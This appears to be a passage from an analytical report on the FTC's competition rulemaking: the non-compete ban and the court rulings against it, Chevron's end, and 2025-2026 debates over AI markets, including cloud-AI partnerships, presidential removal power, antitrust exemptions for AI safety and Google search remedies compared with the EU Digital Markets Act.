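The final text banned all new non-competes. It also stopped employers from enforcing existing ones, except against senior executives, meaning people in policy-making jobs who earned at least $151,164 a year. Someone selling a business could still promise the buyer not to compete. The ban also covered clauses that work like a non-compete, such as one that cancels promised pay if the worker joins a competitor, but it did not generally forbid confidentiality agreements. It did not apply to employers outside the FTC's jurisdiction, including many banks, airlines and non-profits.

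The FTC estimated that about 30 million people, or one in five American workers, had a non-compete. It predicted that the ban would raise the average worker's earnings by $524 a year and create more than 8,500 additional businesses annually. The evidence came largely from studies of what happened when states made non-competes easier or harder to enforce. Such studies can show whether wages rise or fall, but they are less reliable for predicting the size of the effect when a ban covers almost the whole country at once.

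Holyoak and Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that the FTC had no power to make such a rule. They accepted that some non-competes are harmful and said they would support cases against those. But they argued that without non-competes, small businesses might train people less, because a trained employee could leave for a competitor and take trade secrets along. They also pointed to a 1935 Supreme Court decision that struck down industry-wide "codes of fair competition". The Court had contrasted the codes with the FTC's practice of judging particular conduct on evidence, and the dissenters concluded that the FTC stayed within the Constitution by proceeding case by case.

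Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, answered for the majority that Section 5 is forward-looking because it directs the agency to "prevent" unfair methods of competition. They listed 26 rules that the FTC had made under Section 6(g) between 1963 and 1978, most of them based at least partly on its competition authority. The list shows that the practice was long-standing but modest, since most of the rules covered matters such as the size of tablecloths and the length of ladders.

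### Three courts

Ryan LLC, a Texas tax services firm, sued on the day the FTC adopted the rule, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce later joined the case. In a preliminary ruling on 3 July 2024, Judge Ada Brown of the federal district court in northern Texas found that the plaintiffs were likely to win and barred the FTC from enforcing the rule against them. Other employers still had to prepare for the rule to take effect in September.

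On 23 July a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to give ATS Tree Services the same protection. The company had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, since none of its workers had left or said they would. The court also thought the FTC would probably win. It found nothing in Section 6(g) that limits the FTC to procedural rules, and it read the 1975 and 1980 amendments as confirming the agency's power to make binding ones.

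A Florida court took a middle position on 14 August, in a suit by the real estate broker Properties of the Villages. The judge accepted that the FTC can make some binding competition rules, but thought this one probably failed under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's requirement that Congress clearly authorize an agency to decide matters of vast importance. The ban would affect much of the economy and enter a field that states had traditionally regulated, and the judge did not find Sections 5 and 6(g) clear enough to support it. His order protected only the broker. According to the Congressional Research Service, he deliberately left open whether a narrower rule would be lawful.

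The Pennsylvania court had rejected the same argument because earlier FTC rules also had significant economic effects. Both judges considered the same history, but the Florida judge's reading seems closer to the record, since none of the rules on the majority's list rewrote the contracts of 30 million people.

Judge Brown gave her final judgment on 20 August, in *Ryan LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2024), and this time set the rule aside for the whole country. She held that Section 6(g) covers only "housekeeping" rules, and agreed with Merrill and Watts that the lack of a penalty for breaking rules made under it supports that reading. The clause is also seventh in a list of twelve powers, nearly all investigative, and she thought Congress was unlikely to put so large a power there. In her view, the saving clause of 1975 did not help the FTC because it grants no power. She decided the case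 on the statute and did not reach the major questions doctrine.

Parts of the opinion are weakly reasoned. Judge Brown dismissed as "piecemeal" the FTC's argument based on the 1980 definition of a "rule", without explaining what purpose the definition's exclusions would serve if Section 6 allowed only procedural rules. She also wrote that the FTC had "explicitly disclaimed" the power for its first 48 years, but in the passage she quotes from the 1973 octane ruling, the court wrote that the FTC did so "intermittently".

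The judge also found the rule "arbitrary and capricious", meaning unreasonable or badly explained. Courts must strike down an agency's decision on that ground even if the agency had the power to make it. She found that the FTC had relied on a handful of studies of state laws that were all narrower than its own ban, and had not properly explained why it rejected a rule against only the most harmful clauses. The objection about breadth is fair for most states but weaker for California, which has long refused to enforce nearly all non-competes against employees.

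### The end of Chevron deference

Chopra had also said that courts would defer to the FTC's competition rules, and the 2020 essay repeated the point. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The phrase "unfair methods of competition" is very open, so deference would have let the FTC define much of competition law itself. Hurwitz (2022) already doubted that the Supreme Court would defer to more than an incremental change in antitrust law.

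On 28 June 2024, five days before Judge Brown's first ruling, the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. This weakens both the FTC's position in court and the predictability that Chopra and Khan promised, because a company cannot be sure of the agency's definition of an unfair practice until judges have agreed with it. The Court still accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion over how to apply a broad term, and "unfair methods of competition" is plausibly such a term.

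*Loper Bright* did not settle whether Section 6(g) allows binding rules. The FTC had defended its power mainly on the statute's text, and the Pennsylvania court accepted that defence almost four weeks after *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*.

### The dropped appeal

The FTC appealed the Texas judgment to the Fifth Circuit, but Republicans took control of the agency before that court ruled. In September 2025 the commissioners voted 3–1 to drop the appeal and accept the end of the rule, as Katz and colleagues report. Ferguson, who was chairman by the time of this vote, and Holyoak had voted against the rule in 2024.

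No appeals court therefore ruled on the non-compete ban. The 1973 and 1983 decisions in the FTC's favour still stand in their own circuits, and Judge Brown's reading of Section 6(g) does not bind other judges. A future Commission could try a narrower rule of the kind the Florida judge left open, though its opponents could sue in Texas again. Congress could also settle the question by amending the FTC Act. For now, state law determines whether most non-competes are valid, and the FTC has to challenge them case by case.

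## Rules or cases for AI markets, 2025 and 2026

Tim Wu's book *The Age of Extraction*, published in late 2025, is about platforms such as Google and Amazon. As Washington Monthly (2025) points out, Wu focuses on the platforms' economic relationship with the businesses that have to sell through them, while many earlier critics wrote about the platforms' effects on users' privacy and attention.

Wu calls it dangerous and premature to treat a platform as a natural monopoly, as policymakers once treated the Bell System. He favors reviving anti-monopoly policy and adopting neutrality rules that stop a platform from discriminating among the businesses that use it. He also considers countervailing power, meaning more bargaining strength for those who depend on platforms. In the book, he discusses AI partly as a possible cure for economic inequality. He sees some promise in it but doubts that it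 will spread wealth without other measures. His remedies are for platforms in general, and other scholars have written more directly about the AI industry.

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, law professors at Berkeley and Vanderbilt, divide the AI industry into layers, including chips, cloud computing and AI models. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argue that several layers are highly concentrated, partly because of the technology itself. An earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), warns that such concentration can harm users, discourage investment and threaten national security. Narechania and Sitaraman draw their remedies from the law of railways and utilities. A non-discrimination duty, for example, would make a cloud company serve competing AI developers on the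 same terms as its own. Structural separation would go further and keep the company out of the AI model business.

Their argument was tested early when the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a model that, according to Sitaraman in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, matched or beat those of the leading American companies with a fraction of their resources. That weakens the case for regulating models as if only a few companies could make them. It matters less for chips and cloud computing, which a newcomer still has to buy.

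### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

In January 2025, FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. Public reports put Microsoft's investment at $13.75 billion, Amazon's at $8 billion and Google's at $2.55 billion. For the report, the FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions and, unlike Section 6(g), is not in dispute.

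The staff found that the investors received large ownership stakes and rights to a share of revenue, and in some cases exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending". In return, the developers got computing power at a discount. The cloud companies could also see confidential information about their partners' models and finances, although all three were building their own AI products.

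The staff named three risks to watch. A cloud company might limit the computing power it sells to its partner's competitors. The partner might find it hard to move to another cloud, because of its contract or because it had built its systems around one company's technology. The cloud company might also use what it learned from the partner to compete with it. The staff gave no view on whether anyone had broken the law. They had information from only five companies, mostly from before October 2024, and wrote that traditional antitrust tools could take the analysis further.

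Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, supported the report only in part. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Melissa Holyoak joined, he stressed that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. He became chairman days later, and no competition rule followed from the study. A non-discrimination rule for cloud computing would have needed the same disputed authority as the ban on non-competes, which the Commission stopped defending in September 2025.

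### Section 5 without new rules

Mark Meador, another Republican commissioner, wants the FTC to do more with its competition powers, but by bringing cases. In a speech on 14 September 2026, he complained that the agency had come to resemble the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. He said the FTC's leaders had favoured cases they were likely to win, so the agency had never made clear what Section 5 forbids beyond the ordinary antitrust laws. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC's Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan* that he wants it to bring harder cases, whose results would give businesses and courts clearer rules.

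Rohit Chopra had started from the same uncertainty in 2018 and concluded that the FTC should write rules. Meador's method avoids the fight over Section 6(g), but companies would learn little until the cases finished. Meador also called for more market studies, and said that FTC research had helped bring about at least 15 acts of Congress between 1918 and 1998. Informing legislation may be the more realistic use of the AI partnerships report, since a duty that Congress imposed on cloud companies would not depend on Section 6(g). In Law360's *Parsing The Latest Signals On FTC Section 5 Enforcement*, lawyers at Axinn advise companies to expect scrutiny beyond traditional antitrust violations, particularly in technology, labour and essential goods.

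The FTC's best-known proposal of 2026 is an enforcement policy statement on personalized pricing, in which a seller uses data about a customer to set that customer's price. The commissioners voted 2–0 on 19 August to seek comments on it. Durbin (2026), in *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*, reported for the Associated Press that businesses would have to disclose the practice and the types of data used. Although that requirement resembles a rule, the statement would describe when the FTC is likely to sue, and the agency would still have to prove a violation in each case.

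The proposed policy statement also rests on the consumer protection half of Section 5. WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) explains the FTC's theory that shoppers expect to see the same price as everyone else, so a seller who secretly personalizes it may deceive them. Under the same theory, using their data without disclosure or consent may also be unfair. Ferguson acknowledged that the FTC has no authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. Advertising groups objected that the proposal would cause confusion, according to MediaPost's *FTC Personalized Pricing Disclosure Too Vague, Ad Industry Says* (2026). On 28 October, two months after publishing the proposal, the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to supply information about the practice.

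A proposed statement on AI, announced on 1 July, takes the same form. Under it, AI developers who steer a model's answers towards aims that users do not expect would probably be deceiving customers. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the FTC identified no false advertisement or deceived consumer and ignored Supreme Court decisions on free speech. The agency also suggested that Section 5 could override some state AI laws, but admitted that the FTC Act does not expressly do so. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, notes that the FTC has usually treated federal consumer law as a minimum to which states may add. Courts are unlikely to give the FTC's claim much weight, because the Supreme Court has held that agencies have no special authority to decide when federal law displaces state law.

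### Presidential control of the FTC

The AI statement appeared within days of a Supreme Court decision that changed who controls the agency. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without the cause that the FTC Act required. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from such dismissals. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of independent executive agencies.

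The ruling lets a president dismiss commissioners over any rule they write or case they bring. It does not decide whether Section 6(g) allows competition rules. Branch sees the AI statement, which closely follows the administration's AI policy, as an early sign of how the dismissal power will affect the agency. The timing is consistent with that view, but Trump's appointees already ran the agency before the ruling and might well have issued the statement anyway.

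Cases may suffer more than rules. In the FTC's internal trials, the commissioners both bring the complaint and decide the appeal. Defendants who object to this dual role can now add that the president could dismiss the commissioners for deciding the wrong way. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Foreseeability of Disruptive Policy Events*, Kovacic (2026), a former FTC chairman, expects challenges on that ground. He also expects companies to argue that the agency's mandate from Congress, which the Court's majority called "startlingly abstract", is too vague. If that argument succeeded against "unfair methods of competition", it would threaten Meador's cases as much as any rule.

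Other courts have already narrowed what the FTC can do with a case. At a conference in August, summarized in the American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteur's Report* (2026), the former FTC official Monica Vaca said the agency can now get money for consumers only by enforcing existing rules or working with a state. She attributed this to the combined effect of the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling on recovering money and a 2026 Fifth Circuit decision that the FTC could not try deceptive advertising in its own tribunal. This makes consumer protection rules more valuable to the FTC but adds little to the value of competition rules, which have never carried penalties.

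### Safety rules and an antitrust exemption

Much of the 2026 debate about regulating AI concerns safety. Safety rules can work against competition because they are meant to prevent harm even if they make it more expensive to enter a market, while competition rules are meant to help new companies enter or customers leave a supplier. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers and safety, according to a CNBC report summarized in Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026). This investigation is not evidence that the agency has returned to competition rulemaking.

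The two aims came into conflict in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and for permission under antitrust law to coordinate it. Companies need such permission because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products is close to what the Sherman Act was written to stop. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026, Reuters) reports that Ferguson, speaking at Georgetown University on 15 September, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. In his view, they want barriers to new competitors. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration later expressed a similar view, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

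Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since established companies can usually bear the cost of regulation more easily than newcomers, but a self-interested company may still be right about a danger. The two requests also raise separate legal questions. If Congress itself ordered a slowdown, companies would be obeying a statute and would not need permission to agree among themselves. Lina Khan, who also distrusts self-regulation by technology companies, called on Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a narrower debate over whether existing law already permits genuine safety cooperation or agencies should issue clearer guidance.

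### Google's search data and default placement

American courts and European regulators have both tried to give Google's competitors access to its search data and to the default position on phones and browsers. An AI assistant can use search data to give current answers, and it reaches more people if it comes already installed. Because the courts acted in a case and the regulators under a rule, the two approaches can be compared directly.

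| | United States: antitrust case | European Union: Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2020: Justice Department sues | December 2020: European Commission proposes the law |
| Decision about Google | August 2024: court finds an illegal monopoly | September 2023: Commission designates Google a "gatekeeper" |
| Duties | September 2025: court announces its remedy | March 2024: duties take effect |
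| Next steps | December 2025: court settles the details; early 2026: both sides appeal | January 2026: Commission begins to specify duties that affect AI |

The American case concerned Google's payments to Apple, Samsung, browser makers and others to make its search engine the default. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington held that Google had used such agreements to maintain its monopoly illegally, and he found its justifications for them insufficient.

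Thirteen months later the judge refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Instead he barred exclusive distribution agreements and ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data about how people use its results. The remedy lasts six years. AI assistants had no part in the original violation, but the remedy also covers Google's assistant, Gemini, because the judge wanted to stop Google from carrying its dominance in search into AI. Google may still pay for default placement of its search engine and AI apps, but in December 2025 he limited those agreements to one year. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked him to suspend the data-sharing duties during the appeal. The Justice Department appealed too.

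The Digital Markets Act, by contrast, imposes duties on companies without requiring proof that they harmed competition. The European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper mainly on its size and number of users, and the company then has six months to comply. Google must offer competing search engines its data on searches and clicks, on fair terms and with personal details removed. It must also let people change their defaults easily and show them a choice of search engines and browsers.

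Europe therefore had binding duties in a little over three years, about eighteen months before the American remedy. But when the Commission started in 2020, it had already learned a good deal about defaults from an earlier case. It had investigated Google's terms for Android phones for more than three years and fined the company €4.34 billion in 2018.

The early date also helped Google's competitors less than it might seem. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, complained that Google's method of anonymizing the data left out about 99% of searches. In January 2026, almost two years after the duty took effect, the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share and whether AI chatbot providers can have it. It opened parallel proceedings on giving competing AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has. The law gave the Commission six months to finish both.

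The Act was also slow to cover AI defaults. It can require a choice screen for virtual assistants, but only for those the Commission has designated, and the Commission designated none in 2023. The American remedy came later and depends on an appeal, but it covered Gemini from the start. The judge wrote the order in 2025 and could see how the market had changed since European legislators finished the Act, which was before ChatGPT appeared.

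### Practices whose effects vary

Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, objects that such rules ban practices whose effects vary. Price fixing almost always harms customers, so little is lost by forbidding it. Payments for a default position can shut out competitors, but they also fund products that people want. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gets most of its revenue from Google. Judge Mehta allowed the payments to continue partly because a ban could badly hurt companies like Mozilla. By contrast, the Digital Markets Act gives gatekeepers no general defence that a practice does more good than harm.

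The best reply is that lawsuits are slow, as Chopra complained, and that many of the European duties do not ban variable practices. Google kept its agreements for almost five years while the American case went on, and a competitor that failed in that time gets nothing from the remedy. Letting people choose a different assistant does not stop them from choosing Gemini, so a regulator can require that choice without knowing which product is better. The court also had to make predictions. After years of evidence about search, Judge Mehta still had to write general duties for an AI market on which he had made no finding of illegal conduct.

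This reply works well for choice screens and easily changed defaults. It is weaker for compulsory data sharing, which has less predictable benefits and can put users' privacy at risk. Both systems ended up having to work out those details for one company, Washington through a technical committee and Brussels through the Commission's specification proceedings.
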